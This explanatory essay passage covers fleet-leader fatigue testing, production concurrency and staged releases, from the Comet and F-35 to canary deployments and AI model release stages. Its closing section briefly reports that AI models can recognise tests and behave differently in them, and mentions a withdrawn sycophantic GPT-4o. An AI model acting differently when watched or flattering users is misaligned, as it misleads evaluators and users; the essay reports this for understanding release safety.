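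Impellizzeri and colleagues checked this kind of calculation against cracks in the F-4 fighter, which had an unusually large test program of five complete wing and centre-fuselage structures and two half-wings. The calculations predicted the first cracks very well at one of three critical places, but not at the other two. The probable causes were differences in how workers had assembled one joint and buffeting of the outer wing, neither of which would have been reflected in a β taken from other structures.

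### Will a lead unit fail first?

A fatigue test article can run several lifetimes ahead of the fleet, but lead units in service are rarely so far in front. Suppose that N units enter service on the same day and that m of them run k times as hard as the rest. Under the Weibull formula, an ordinary unit's failure rate after time t is proportional to t^(β−1). A lead unit's rate at the same moment is k^β times as high, because it has accumulated k times the use and is also adding to it k times as fast. This ratio never changes, so the chance that the first failure occurs in the lead group equals the group's share of the total risk:

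m·k^β / (m·k^β + N − m)

The following figures are illustrative calculations for 12 lead units in an invented fleet of 600.

| How hard the lead units run | β = 1 (chance failures) | β = 3 | β = 6 (strong wear-out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the rest | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| 2 times | 4% | 14% | 57% |
| 3 times | 6% | 36% | 94% |

If the lead units in the invented fleet ran at only 1.25 times the others' rate instead of twice, a shortfall like that of the F100's lead engines, the chance that the first failure occurs in the lead group would fall from 57 percent to 7 percent, even for a part with strong wear-out. To restore the 57 percent chance at that rate, the operator would need about 153 lead units instead of 12. Running a few units harder also raises the chance more than adding units does. With β at 6, doubling the lead group to 24 raises it from 57 to 73 percent, while running the original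 12 at three times the others' rate raises it to 94 percent.

### Looking for cracks before parts break

These odds are poor partly because they cover only failures. A part usually cracks long before it breaks, so an inspector who finds the crack gets the same warning much sooner.

If cracks become visible after half the use that would break a part, 2k replaces k for the lead group in the formula. With β at 6 and lead units running twice as hard as the rest, the chance of seeing a crack in the lead group before anything breaks elsewhere is 99 percent. If they run only 1.25 times as hard, the chance is 83 percent, compared with 7 percent if the operator waits for a failure.

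This assumes that inspectors look often and see each crack as soon as it is visible. If they never noticed the cracks in half of the lead units, the chances would fall to about 97 and 70 percent, still far better than waiting. Inspection also gives engineers a crack length from every cracked unit, which they can use to estimate how fast the cracks are growing.

Boeing's inspection programs for older airliners use fleet leaders in this way. Goranson writes that extra fatigue inspections often begin when the leaders reach 75 percent of their design life. Airliners past 50 percent then become candidates for inspection, so the number of candidates grows as the fleet ages.

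### What more units cannot supply

Adding lead units is a poor substitute for running them longer. Under the Weibull formula, the expected number of failures among n units run for time T is roughly n(T/α)^β while failures are still rare. If engineers halve the length of a test, they need 2^β times as many units to expect the same number of failures, which is 64 times as many when β is 6.

Some damage also takes calendar time to develop, however heavily the units are used. Goranson notes that protective coatings are more likely to break down as an aircraft ages, while a spill or a leaking seal can start corrosion at any age. Inspecting 1,000 new aircraft may reveal the effects of spills but reveals little about 20-year-old coatings. Similarly, a million people who use an AI model for one day accumulate almost 2,740 years of use, but none of them can show an effect that takes a year to develop.

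Rare failures pose the opposite problem, because only a large fleet accumulates enough exposure to reveal them. If an engine fault occurs at random about once in 100,000 flight hours, engineers need 300,000 hours for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Twelve lead engines flying 50 hours a month would take about 42 years to reach that total, while a fleet of 600 flying 20 hours a month would take about two.

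In its 1980 audit, GAO called such engine problems "only statistically visible" and expected them to emerge only as large numbers of production engines accumulated flying time. Fighter engines had once taken three or four years and about 200,000 flight hours to mature. By 1980, defence officials were talking of six to eight years and a million hours.

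## Why do some lead units miss the defect that the fleet has?

The formulas for choosing the number of lead units assume that engineers draw them at random from the fleet. In practice, a lead unit may differ from the rest of the fleet in its history, production run, or operating conditions. If that difference affects the defect, the lead unit can stay sound while the others fail. Adding more lead units with the same difference won't help.

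### The Comet's test cabin

The de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in service in May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to hold about 50 percent more pressure than usual. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent deformation. De Havilland tested two sections of cabin to twice the working pressure. The company believed that a cabin able to survive this test would never fail from fatigue in service, and British airworthiness officials agreed.

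By 1953 engineers were less sure, and de Havilland began a fatigue test on the front section it had already overloaded. By September the skin had failed at the corner of a window, after 18,000 pressurizations, about 16,000 of them in the new test. De Havilland wanted each Comet to last 10,000 flights, and none had yet made more than about 800, so the company concluded that it had an ample margin.

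On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba after 1,290 pressurized flights, and all 35 people aboard died. Comets returned to service in March, after de Havilland had modified every part it suspected. On 8 April another broke up near Naples after 900 flights, killing 21 people.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, then tested a whole Comet in a tank, pumping water into the cabin to simulate the pressure of each flight. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurized flights. The cabin burst at a window corner after another 1,830 simulated flights, for a total of 3,060, about a sixth of what the test section had withstood.

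Strain gauges showed that normal cabin pressure produced a stress of about 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of the window corner. The alloy's breaking strength was about 65,000. De Havilland doubted the measurement, because twice the pressure should have meant a stress of 86,000, enough to tear the test section apart. But metal can stretch permanently before it breaks, and this also explains how the overload lengthened the section's life. Suppose, for simplicity, that the alloy starts to stretch permanently at 60,000:

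1. At twice the working pressure, the metal at the corner reaches 60,000 and then stretches without taking more stress. Most of the surrounding skin is under much less stress and stretches only elastically, like a spring.
2. When the pressure falls, the surrounding skin returns to its original size. The corner is now slightly too large for its place, so the skin squeezes it. This leaves a compression of about 26,000, the difference between 86,000 and 60,000. Engineers call it residual stress.
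3. On the next normal pressurization, the cabin adds 43,000 of tension at the corner. The first 26,000 only cancels the compression, so the tension peaks at about 17,000.

Fatigue cracks grow much more slowly when the peak tension is lower. The airliners had never received this protection, because their own proof tests went only to one and a third times the working pressure. In this example, such a test would raise the tension at the corner to about 57,000, not quite enough to stretch the metal permanently, so every later flight would apply the full 43,000.

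The court called this "a partial explanation". The test section also had a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, which may have changed the stress around them. Fatigue life also varies between nominally identical structures. At such high stress, the court expected the longest life to be at least nine times the shortest. If the test section was as strong as any Comet, the weakest might have failed at about 2,000 flights. That is still more than twice the Naples aircraft's total, so this variation alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

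De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that the overloads might lengthen the section's life. He thought the margin was large enough to allow for this, but the overloads had themselves produced much of that margin. The court considered his view reasonable given what engineers knew in 1953.

A later test revealed another difference between laboratory and service. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes loading another retired Comet with cabin pressure alone. The earlier tank test had also bent the wings to imitate gusts. In the pressure-only test, the cabin lasted about twice as long and its cracks grew about a quarter as fast.

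| Comet fuselage | Overloaded to twice working pressure? | Source of fatigue loads | Pressurizations at failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | Yes | Laboratory, pressure only | 18,000 |
| Second retired airliner | No | Service, then pressure only | About 6,000, when a crack was close to bursting the cabin |
| First retired airliner | No | Service, then pressure and wing loads | 3,060 |
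| Elba airliner | No | Service | 1,290 |
| Naples airliner | No | Service | 900 |

Five fuselages are too few to separate the effect of loading from scatter, but the cabins failed sooner when the loads were closer to those of real flight, as an engineer would expect.

In July 1956, Britain changed its rules to require manufacturers to run the fatigue test on a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work", according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. This kept manufacturers from repeating de Havilland's mistake, but heavy loads during a fatigue test can have the same effect as an earlier strength test, as the US Air Force found with the KC-135's marker loads.

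### The flaw in the F-111's wing

The F-111's fatigue tests were quite good at finding generic defects. Lincoln reports that the structure joining the wings failed after only a few hundred hours because of a broken bolt. In February 1969 it failed again at a hole for a bracket, and engineers found more cracks when they checked 23 similar holes. A new test article with both problems corrected lasted 8,000 hours before a bulkhead failed. Engineers fixed the bulkhead, and testing continued to 16,000 hours.

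None of this could reveal the forging crack in the steel wing fitting of the F-111 that crashed that December after about 100 flight hours. The factory had inspected the fitting three ways. The magnetic test was too weak for such a large, awkwardly shaped part, the ultrasonic test couldn't detect a crack at that angle, and the crack was probably too tightly closed to show on an X-ray. Fatigue had extended the crack by only a narrow band when the wing came off.

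The Air Force never found the same failure in another F-111, which gave it some reason to treat this as a one-off defect. But other aircraft had failed early from different flaws. One F-5 fighter lost a wing after 1,900 hours because a tool had gouged the metal, although the F-5 had completed 16,000 test hours without failure. Tiffany and colleagues cite an Air Force study of 12 fleets in the late 1960s, in which more than 56 percent of fatigue cracks had started at manufacturing or material flaws.

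The flaws were one-offs, but the aircraft shared a design that could not tolerate them. Their makers had used strong but brittle metals at high stress, often with no second part to carry the load if the first broke. In the F-5's wing, a crack about 0.2 inches long was enough to cause failure. A well-made test article can run for many lifetimes without exposing this weakness, because it has no flaw from which an early crack can grow.

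Until then, the Air Force had used an approach called safe-life, which relied on scatter factors and assumed that no new aircraft had a serious flaw. In the early 1970s it changed to damage tolerance, which the FAA later adopted for airliners. Air Force engineers assume that each critical part leaves the factory with a crack in the worst place, usually 0.05 inches long at the edge of a fastener hole. They normally require an inspection within half the time this crack would take to become dangerous.

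Engineers still use fatigue tests to learn where cracks start and how fast they grow, but since the change they no longer rely on the test article to represent the worst-made aircraft in the fleet. The assumed crack represents that aircraft instead, as long as the crack is at least as large as the flaws the factory misses.

The F-111's dangerous cracks were too small for ordinary inspection to find reliably, so the Air Force relied on its cold load tests. If an aircraft survives one, any crack it has must be shorter than the length that would break the wing in warmer flight. Engineers can calculate how many hours a crack would take to grow to that length. The Air Force at first repeated the test about every 1,500 flight hours, and later every 3,000. According to Lincoln, every aircraft that failed one of these tests would otherwise have failed in service, at an age the fatigue test had supposedly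 shown to be safe.

### San Onofre's steam generators

Manufacturing differences can also make a shared design error much worse in some units than in others. In a pressurized-water reactor, hot water from the core flows through thousands of thin tubes in a steam generator and boils a separate supply of water around them. If a tube wears through, radioactive water leaks into the steam system.

The San Onofre plant in California replaced the steam generators in both of its working reactors, starting with Unit 2. According to the NRC, when the trouble began in early 2012, Unit 2's new generators had run for the equivalent of about 1.7 years at full power and Unit 3's for about one year. Unit 2 was therefore the lead unit by a wide margin.

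But a tube leaked in Unit 3 first, on 31 January 2012. Eight of that unit's tubes failed strength tests in March, according to the inspection report (NRC, 2012). Unit 2 had been shut down since 10 January for scheduled work. The first inspection of its new generators revealed accelerated wear on 6 February, according to a draft order by CPUC, the state's utilities regulator. An inspection four weeks earlier might have given the owner some warning, but the owner would probably have underestimated the danger, because Unit 3's tubes had worn against one another and were in much worse condition than Unit 2's.

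In a press release, NRC (2012) blamed manufacturing issues and faulty computer modelling that did not adequately predict conditions inside the generators. The agency's web page on the inspection, *Augmented Inspection Team*, describes weak control of the design and its modelling as a potential cause common to both units. The modelling error can explain why both units had unexpected wear, but not why the wear was worse in the newer generators.

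Supports between the tubes are meant to press against them and stop them vibrating in the fast-flowing steam. The manufacturer, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, found that this contact was weaker on average in Unit 3 than in Unit 2. Unit 3's tubes could therefore start to vibrate and hit each other in conditions that Unit 2's tubes withstood. Unit 3 needed its own inspection, even though Unit 2 had run for months longer.

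The inspection left two questions open about the exact cause of the wear, and NRC (2013) reviewed them again the following year. By then the owner had decided to retire both reactors while the agency was still considering a restart (NRC, *SONGS Steam Generator Tube Degradation*), so nobody will find out whether Unit 2 would eventually have had the same trouble.

### Cracks in France's younger reactors

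The stress corrosion that EDF discovered in late 2021 first appeared at Civaux 1, one of the N4 reactors, which were then the youngest operating in France. EDF found the most serious cracking in the N4 series and in some of the later 1,300-megawatt reactors. The 900-megawatt reactors, some of them more than 40 years old, were much less affected. If wear had controlled the defect, the oldest units should have shown it first.

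EDF and ASN attributed the difference between the N4s and the older reactors mainly to pipe layout. In some long, nearly horizontal sections, hot water can lie above cooler water. The top of the pipe then expands more than the bottom, which bends the pipe and pulls on its welds. Welding has already left residual stress there, also in the harmful direction. The older reactors have a different layout, so the same corrosive water had less effect on them, and decades of good results from their pipes were poor evidence about the N4s.

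Ranking the pipes by layout was better than ranking the reactors by age, but it also missed an important case. In early 2023 EDF found a deep crack at Penly 1, in a pipe it had considered unlikely to crack because of its shape. The builders had repaired the cracked weld twice during construction, which can change the stresses in the metal. As with the Comet's test section, the design drawings did not show this history.

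### Flying harder than the test assumed

A lead unit can represent the fleet when engineers test it and become misleading later. This happened with the Air Force's T-38 trainer when pilots began to fly it differently but the inspection intervals stayed the same. Suppose a crack takes 2,000 flight hours to become dangerous and inspectors check for it every 1,000. If new manoeuvres make the crack grow three times as fast, it can become dangerous in about 670 hours, between one inspection and the next.

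Engineers who use damage tolerance still face this problem, because they need to know the loads to calculate how fast a crack will grow. In November 2007, an F-15C fighter broke in two behind the cockpit during a training exercise. Tiffany and colleagues trace the accident to a longeron whose metal was between 0.039 and 0.073 inches thick where the crack began, when it should have been at least 0.09 inches.

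This looked like another one-off defect until inspectors found cracks in nine other F-15Cs. The cracks were well advanced in three of them, two of which had only minor manufacturing faults. Closer analysis showed that this part of the longeron was highly stressed even when made correctly. The original fatigue test had missed the weak spot because its loads were too mild by a factor of ten or more compared with how pilots actually flew, and because the test aircraft probably had no thin longeron.

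The Air Force's engineers had the right method but had not applied it to the right place. If they had done so with accurate loads and a proper stress analysis, the Air Force would have inspected the accident aircraft at least twice before it broke up.

### Making lead units more representative

The simplest remedy is to test more than one article. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation inquiry expected that a new airliner would need two complete cabins, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. Using separate articles prevents the first test from spoiling the second, but it does much less to find rare flaws. If one aircraft in 100 has a bad forging, five randomly chosen test articles have only about a 5 percent chance of including one.

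Engineers can also take lead units from different production batches, as the Air Force did with its F100 engines. At San Onofre, this would have meant inspecting both units early instead of relying on the one that started first. Knowing which differences matter is difficult, however. EDF had always known that its reactors had different pipe layouts, but it had no reason to group them by layout until the cracks appeared.

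Load recorders help when use changes, but somebody has to pay for them and keep analysing their data for decades. The F-15 program manager blamed the 2007 accident on complacency and a lack of money in the structural safety program.

Deliberately harsh treatment can compensate when a lead unit would otherwise face milder conditions than the fleet, as trial fuel does in some parts of a reactor core. But harsher treatment doesn't always reveal a defect sooner. Lincoln counts 367 cracks in the first KC-135 test article and 1,060 in the second, which engineers tested with the highest loads reduced.

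## When does a warning come too late to protect the rest?

Even a lead unit that closely resembles the rest can reveal a defect too late to help them. After it cracks, people have to notice the damage, explain it, design a remedy and fit that remedy to every other unit. They have enough time only if

lead margin > time to notice + time to explain + time to design + time to fit

with the margin measured in calendar time. The F100's lead engines had a short margin because they flew too little. Continued production causes trouble on the other side of the formula, since every new unit with the old part is one more to repair.

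Suppose a factory delivers 10 machines a month, all with a part that becomes dangerous after 60 months of ordinary use. One of the first machines runs 2.5 times as hard, so its part becomes dangerous in month 24. The first ordinary machines will reach that point in month 60, which leaves a margin of 36 months. Inspectors notice the damage after 3 months, and engineers take another 6 to explain it and 12 more to design and test a better part. By then it is month 45, and the factory has built 450 machines with the old part, 210 of them since the lead machine's part became dangerous.

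Workshops can refit 5 machines a month, starting with the oldest. They finish the first 150 in time and then fall behind. The last machine reaches its limit in month 105 but doesn't get its new part until month 135.

| What the maker does | Machines to refit | Longest time a machine stands idle |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps building, refits 5 a month | 450 | 30 months |
| Pauses production from month 27 to month 45, refits 5 a month | 270 | 12 months |
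| Keeps building, refits 10 a month | 450 | None, with 15 months to spare |

### Building the F-35 while testing it

In July 2010 Lockheed Martin began fatigue testing a complete F-35B, the version of the fighter that can land vertically. It had to survive 16,000 simulated hours, twice its intended service life. That November, engineers saw unusual data from the test instruments and ordered a special inspection, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (2010). Inspectors found cracks in a rear bulkhead, a major structural part, after about 1,500 simulated hours. At the program's ratio of two test hours to one in service, that result would support about 750 hours of flying.

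Lockheed acknowledged a design error. By December 2011 customers had ordered 58 F-35s, and the program planned another 485 before testing ended, FlightGlobal reported. This overlap of testing and production is called concurrency. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2013) compares US purchases with the flight-test results available when the Pentagon made each year's decision:

| Fiscal year | Total US aircraft bought | Share of flight testing completed |
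|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 14 | Under 1% |
| 2010 | 58 | 2% |
| 2012 | 121 | 22% |
| 2014 (planned) | 179 | 54% |
| 2016 (planned) | 289 | 91% |

After the bulkhead cracked, engineers re-examined the structure and found many other parts in all three versions that would not last. The most troublesome was a wing-root rib, which had cracked in the F-35A's fatigue test. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2012) reports that 63 aircraft needed a modified rib, the F-35As before 574 flight hours and the F-35Bs before 750. An F-35A that flies 20 hours a month reaches 574 hours in under two and a half years.

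The F-35B on the rig cracked again at about 7,000 and 9,000 hours. Veitch and Laprade's *Recent Developments in the Joint Strike Fighter Durability Testing* reports that, for the first two sets of cracks, early aircraft would get steel reinforcing straps and later ones a redesigned bulkhead. The areas that cracked at 9,000 hours had no room for thicker metal, so Lockheed turned to laser shock peening, in which laser pulses vaporize a coating under a film of water and the resulting shock wave leaves the metal's surface permanently compressed. This residual stress resists cracking, as it did in the Comet's test cabin, but here engineers create it deliberately and in every aircraft.

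Qualifying the same treatment for one part of the F-22 fighter had taken four years. Lockheed expected to finish the F-35B work in November 2017. By the time the factory could adopt the treatment, 111 earlier F-35Bs would need it done in a depot.

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported that the program suspended the F-35B durability test in February 2017, after two lifetimes of testing. Mechanics had repaired the test aircraft so often that it no longer represented the production aircraft. FlightGlobal reported that DOT&E later concluded that early F-35Bs might last as little as 2,100 flight hours instead of 8,000, and that the first would reach their limit in 2026. Lockheed pointed to planned modifications. The War Zone's *USMC’s Older F-35Bs May Only Be Able To Fly Around A Quarter* noted that nobody yet knew whether design changes had made later aircraft much more durable.

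To find out, the program ordered a second test airframe with the redesigned structure used from the ninth production lot onward, DOT&E reported. But by the end of 2016, customers had already contracted for all 285 aircraft in the first nine lots, according to GAO. The new test airframe would therefore enter production after the first aircraft of the same design.

### Was early production worth the repairs?

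The head of the F-35 program said in 2011 that the repair bill "sucks the wind out of your lungs". Outside estimates at the time ranged from $440 million to $5.4 billion, depending on how many aircraft needed changes and how much each would cost. In 2013 the program office expected to spend about $900 million on the first four annual contracts, or $15.5 million for each US aircraft, and $827 million on the next six. Drew later reported an official total of $1.69 billion, including $500 million for problems the Pentagon expected but had not yet found. Inside Defense reported that the following year's estimate was $1.76 billion. These figures cover all faults found in testing, including the cracks.

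The F-35 program started production early partly because its managers believed that digital design and simulation would leave few surprises for the tests. Workers could also move from test aircraft to production aircraft without a costly break, and a steadily growing production line would become more efficient. Lockheed argued that slower deliveries would force the armed services to keep older fighters flying. Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's chief buyer, described the problem as a balance between building "too fast [or] too slow", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Make or Break Time for the F-35* (2011).

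Some of this proved right, as the factory needed 149,000 labour hours for the first production F-35A and about 94,000 for one delivered 19 months later. Waiting was expensive too. Because the F-35 was late, the Air Force and Navy expected to spend almost $5 billion extending the lives of 450 older fighters. By comparison, the retrofits came to about 3 percent of the $57.8 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on F-35s before flight testing ended.

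The trust in simulation was less justified. Managers had removed flight tests because early results matched the simulations. The Pentagon's test director called this "a mistake", and the program restored the tests at extra cost. GAO also blames the overlap between testing and production for much of the cost and delay of the first four contracts, so the overlap cost more than the retrofits alone. Some early F-35Bs may never fly the hours their buyers paid for, even with straps. The argument for early production is much stronger for parts that mechanics can easily replace than for the structure that supports the wings.

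The Pentagon reduced the damage by buying more slowly. By 2012, it had cut the number of F-35s it planned to buy by 2017 to 365, from 1,591 in the plan of ten years earlier. But production still overlapped with testing. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that new F-35s went straight into storage in 2024 while engineers were still testing their upgraded computers and software.

### New engines for the B-52

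The US Air Force is planning a similar overlap for its 76 B-52 bombers, which it wants to keep flying into the 2050s. GAO's *B-52 Bomber* (2026) examines a program of more than $15.4 billion to replace their engines. Production is due to start in the last quarter of 2028, at the same time as developmental flight testing. Since its original plan, the Air Force has delayed those tests by four years but production by only 27 months.

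In 2023, officials in the B-52 engine replacement program compared starting production before, during and after the main flight tests. They found that an earlier start carried more risk, but chose the earliest. They argue that waiting would be riskier because the current engines are hard to maintain. Mechanics depend almost entirely on parts taken from other B-52 engines, and a 2017 Air Force analysis concluded that this could not continue after fiscal year 2030. The officials also say that laboratory tests will reveal some faults first, and that they will approve production in several lots, with a chance to check progress before each one.

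GAO says that the first approval starts work across the whole supply chain, and that stopping it afterward is difficult and inefficient. Fixing a fault can take two years. In June 2023, wind-tunnel tests revealed uneven airflow into the new engines, which could make their fans stall in flight, and engineers did not verify a new inlet until June 2025. If a flight test revealed a similar fault, the factory might build two years' worth of faulty parts before a fix was ready.

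GAO wants the Air Force to delay production until it has repeated its risk analysis, because costs have risen by 24 percent and testing has slipped another year since 2023. The Air Force partly agreed, saying that a new analysis would be useful but need not mean a delay. GAO replied that there are about two years left to do the work, which makes the request hard to refuse, whatever the analysis concludes. The bombers also have some protection that the early F-35s lacked. The Air Force doesn't plan to begin installing the engines until fiscal year 2031, so many of the faults found before then would be in parts that are not yet on an aircraft.

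### The 737 MAX between two crashes

A warning can also reach the right people while the fleet keeps flying. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed. One faulty sensor could make MCAS, an automatic control system, repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond, and on 3 December it completed an analysis of the remaining risk, according to FlightGlobal.

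The FAA estimated that without a fix, the flaw in the 737 MAX would cause 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the fleet's life of 30 to 40 years. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* explains that any figure above 0.02 crashes requires at least an airworthiness directive. The FAA had already issued one and let flights continue while Boeing prepared a software fix that both expected to be quick. Aerospace America reported that the FAA's administrator later told Congress the agency had believed the directive was sufficient. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, and regulators then grounded the plane. The two accidents killed 346 people.

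A total of 15.4 crashes over 35 years would average one about every 27 months. At that rate, the chance of a crash in the 14 weeks between the analysis and the second accident was about 11 percent. The chance would have been lower for the fleet of 2018, which was far smaller than the 4,800 aircraft the FAA assumed. Officials could therefore have thought a short wait tolerable, but only if they trusted the estimate.

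AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA expected 99 of 100 crews to follow its directive on the 737 MAX and react within 10 seconds. The agency had little reason to trust that figure, and if 10 crews in 100 failed instead of one, the predicted number of crashes could be ten times as high. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, recalled asking several pilots for a similar estimate for a different analysis. Their answers varied hugely, and he settled on 1 in 100. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* records that in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had already shown that some crews might react too slowly to MCAS.

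Waiting for more warning signs from older aircraft would not have helped either. A sensor can fail at any age, so even a 737 MAX newer than the one that had crashed was at risk.

### Who can stop the other units?

A manufacturer can stop building and delivering aircraft, but it usually can't ground the ones it has already sold. Before the Aloha accident, Boeing could not make airlines inspect the fuselage joints that the FAA's order left out. An operator can park its aircraft or shut down its reactor, but operators with the same evidence may decide differently. Taishan's owners kept running a reactor that EDF would have shut down under the procedures it uses in France.

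In civil aviation, a regulator can act on the whole fleet at once. Through an airworthiness directive, the FAA can order inspections or repairs by a deadline, restrict how crews fly, or ban flights until owners have made a change. It can also set earlier deadlines for the most urgent cases, as it did with the 737NG's pickle forks. But a directive protects the fleet only if the action it requires works. The first 737 MAX directive depended on crews performing well in an emergency that few had practised.

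Grounding a fleet gives engineers time even after the lead margin has run out. Parked aircraft still corrode, but they suffer no fatigue damage from flying, and their sensors can't cause a crash.

In a military program, one organisation often buys the aircraft, flies them and decides whether to ground them, so it can act quickly, but it also suffers most from a delay. The company that runs an AI model has even more direct control, since it can switch its users back to an earlier version without asking them to repair anything.

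### The cost of a false alarm

The first sign of a defect is often ambiguous, since a crack may come from a one-off flaw or from the test itself. Suppose that stopping production costs $100 million, and that continuing costs $2 billion if the defect turns out to be generic. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a generic defect is above 5 percent. But if the maker pays for the whole stop and only half of the later repairs, stopping saves it money only when that chance is above 10 percent. At 7 percent it would keep building, even though stopping would have a lower expected total cost.

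Contracts can widen or narrow this gap. In the fifth annual F-35 production contract, Lockheed and the government agreed to split equally the cost of known changes caused by the overlap. That gave Lockheed a reason to avoid repairs, but it also had reasons to stay on schedule. In 2010 it could earn $7 million for each of five milestones, and it reached only one on time.

Schedule pressure affects judgement inside a company too. In 2018 Boeing employees complained about faults in the MAX's flight simulators. One wrote that the schedule left no time for corrections, and another that managers failed to see that "a delay would be less costly than the incurred costs". Boeing later said it was confident that the simulators worked properly. The company had also discouraged airlines from requiring simulator training, because a training requirement would have made the MAX less attractive to buyers.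 In June 2017, when Lion Air seemed likely to need the training, Boeing's chief technical pilot told a colleague that he was scrambling to change that.

Some warnings are false alarms. In 2013, the Pentagon grounded every F-35 because of one cracked turbine blade. The armed forces lost flying time, but they could resume flights once inspectors had cleared the other engines. Stopping a factory is harder to reverse, because skilled workers may leave and suppliers lose orders.

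A maker can also slow production instead of stopping it. In 2011 a Pentagon panel found no F-35 fault serious enough to halt production, but recommended holding US orders at 30 aircraft a year until Lockheed had shown that the design was mature. In the invented factory, halving production from month 27 until the new part is ready would leave 360 machines to refit, compared with 270 after a complete pause. Halving production would keep the factory open, and the longest wait would be 12 months in both cases.

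## How is a new AI model released to a few users first?

A company that runs software on its own servers can give a new version to 1 percent of its users and change that share at any time. Engineers call this small first step a canary release, after the canaries that coal miners carried because gas overcame the birds before it overcame people.

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance on running reliable services, describes the method:

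1. Engineers send a small share of users' requests, say 5 percent, to the new version. The other requests still go to the old version, which serves as the control group.
2. They choose a few measurements, perhaps a dozen at most, that track problems users would notice, such as failed requests and slow replies.
3. They wait until the new version has handled a representative mix of requests. The wait should include a busy period, because some faults appear only under heavy load.
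4. They compare the two groups. If the new version does about as well as the old one, they give it to a larger group and check again. If it does clearly worse, they return everyone to the old version, which is called a rollback.

In Google's example, a new version fails 20 percent of its requests. Because this version, the canary, receives only 5 percent of all requests, only 1 percent of the total fail. Engineers who watch only the total could miss such a small rise, so they need a separate count for each version. They also need to run both versions at the same time. If they compared the old version on Sunday with the new one on Monday, they could mistake the effect of the working week for a fault.

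The waiting period depends on how much traffic the canary gets. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a second and normally fails one in 1,000. A 5 percent canary handles 3,000 requests in its first minute, so a sound version should fail about three. A version with a 50 percent higher failure rate should fail four or five, and the difference could easily be chance. After 30 minutes, the sound version should have failed about 90 requests and the worse one about 135, a gap that is very unlikely to be chance. But a team that releases a new version every day can't watch each one for a week, and Google advises against running several canaries at once because they can distort one another's measurements.

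Canary releases catch only some faults. The navigation company Waze estimates that they can prevent a quarter of its incidents (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*).

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, it released a routine update to the software's rules for recognising attacks, according to its preliminary review (CrowdStrike, 2024). The update went to customers without a staged rollout and crashed millions of computers.

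CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the rules, which could refer to 21 pieces of data, and the software, which supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never tried to read it. When one of the new rules required a particular value, the software read memory beyond the end of the 20-item list and crashed Windows.

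The company's 12 automated test cases had also accepted any value in the 21st place. The first rules of this type had too, so their months of working on customers' computers were no evidence about the missing item.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the software itself in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, the technology news site The Stack reported, and customers could choose which of their computers received the latest version. The rule updates, meant to counter new attacks quickly, skipped these steps. Delaying such an update leaves customers exposed for longer. But this fault caused a crash the next time Windows sent the software a certain kind of notice, so a canary on a few thousand computers would probably have revealed it soon enough to spare the rest.

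CrowdStrike now tests new rules on a canary group, then releases them to successively larger groups, waiting at each step. Customers can decide where and when to accept them. Separately, the company corrected the mismatch and made the software check the length of the list before reading from it. Those repairs address one known defect, while the staged rollout also offers some protection against unknown ones.

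### From test questions to every user

AI companies test a new model in several ways before releasing it to all users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, describes the sequence for ChatGPT.

The release begins with offline evaluations, which involve no users. The model answers prepared questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an additional test that is closer to real use. Engineers take past conversations, remove the old model's last answer, and have the new model write another. They then search the new answers for unwanted behaviour and estimate how often it will occur after release.

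OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations, with users' identifying details removed. The median estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical estimate would be 15 or about 7. Some estimates were much further off. Unlike metal, AI models can often recognise a test and may behave differently in one, but the simulation reduced this problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, while it classified almost all of the examples from some traditional evaluations as tests.

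The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so at ChatGPT's scale it can miss flaws that affect many people.

Staff also try the model. At OpenAI, experienced model designers talk to it at length and judge whether its answers feel right. Such trials are less informative if staff use a different version from the one customers will get. In April 2026, Anthropic promised in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of a version for testing new features.

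OpenAI also runs safety evaluations, which can block a release. For its most advanced models it adds red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behaviour. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, all of which can make their evaluations less rigorous.

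Some models then go to a small group of customers in a limited preview. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced one on 26 June, at the US government's request. The company wanted to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they interfered with legitimate work. Bloomberg put the number of partners at 20, according to The Stack. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began opening the model to the public on 9 July, so the preview had a lead margin of 13 days.

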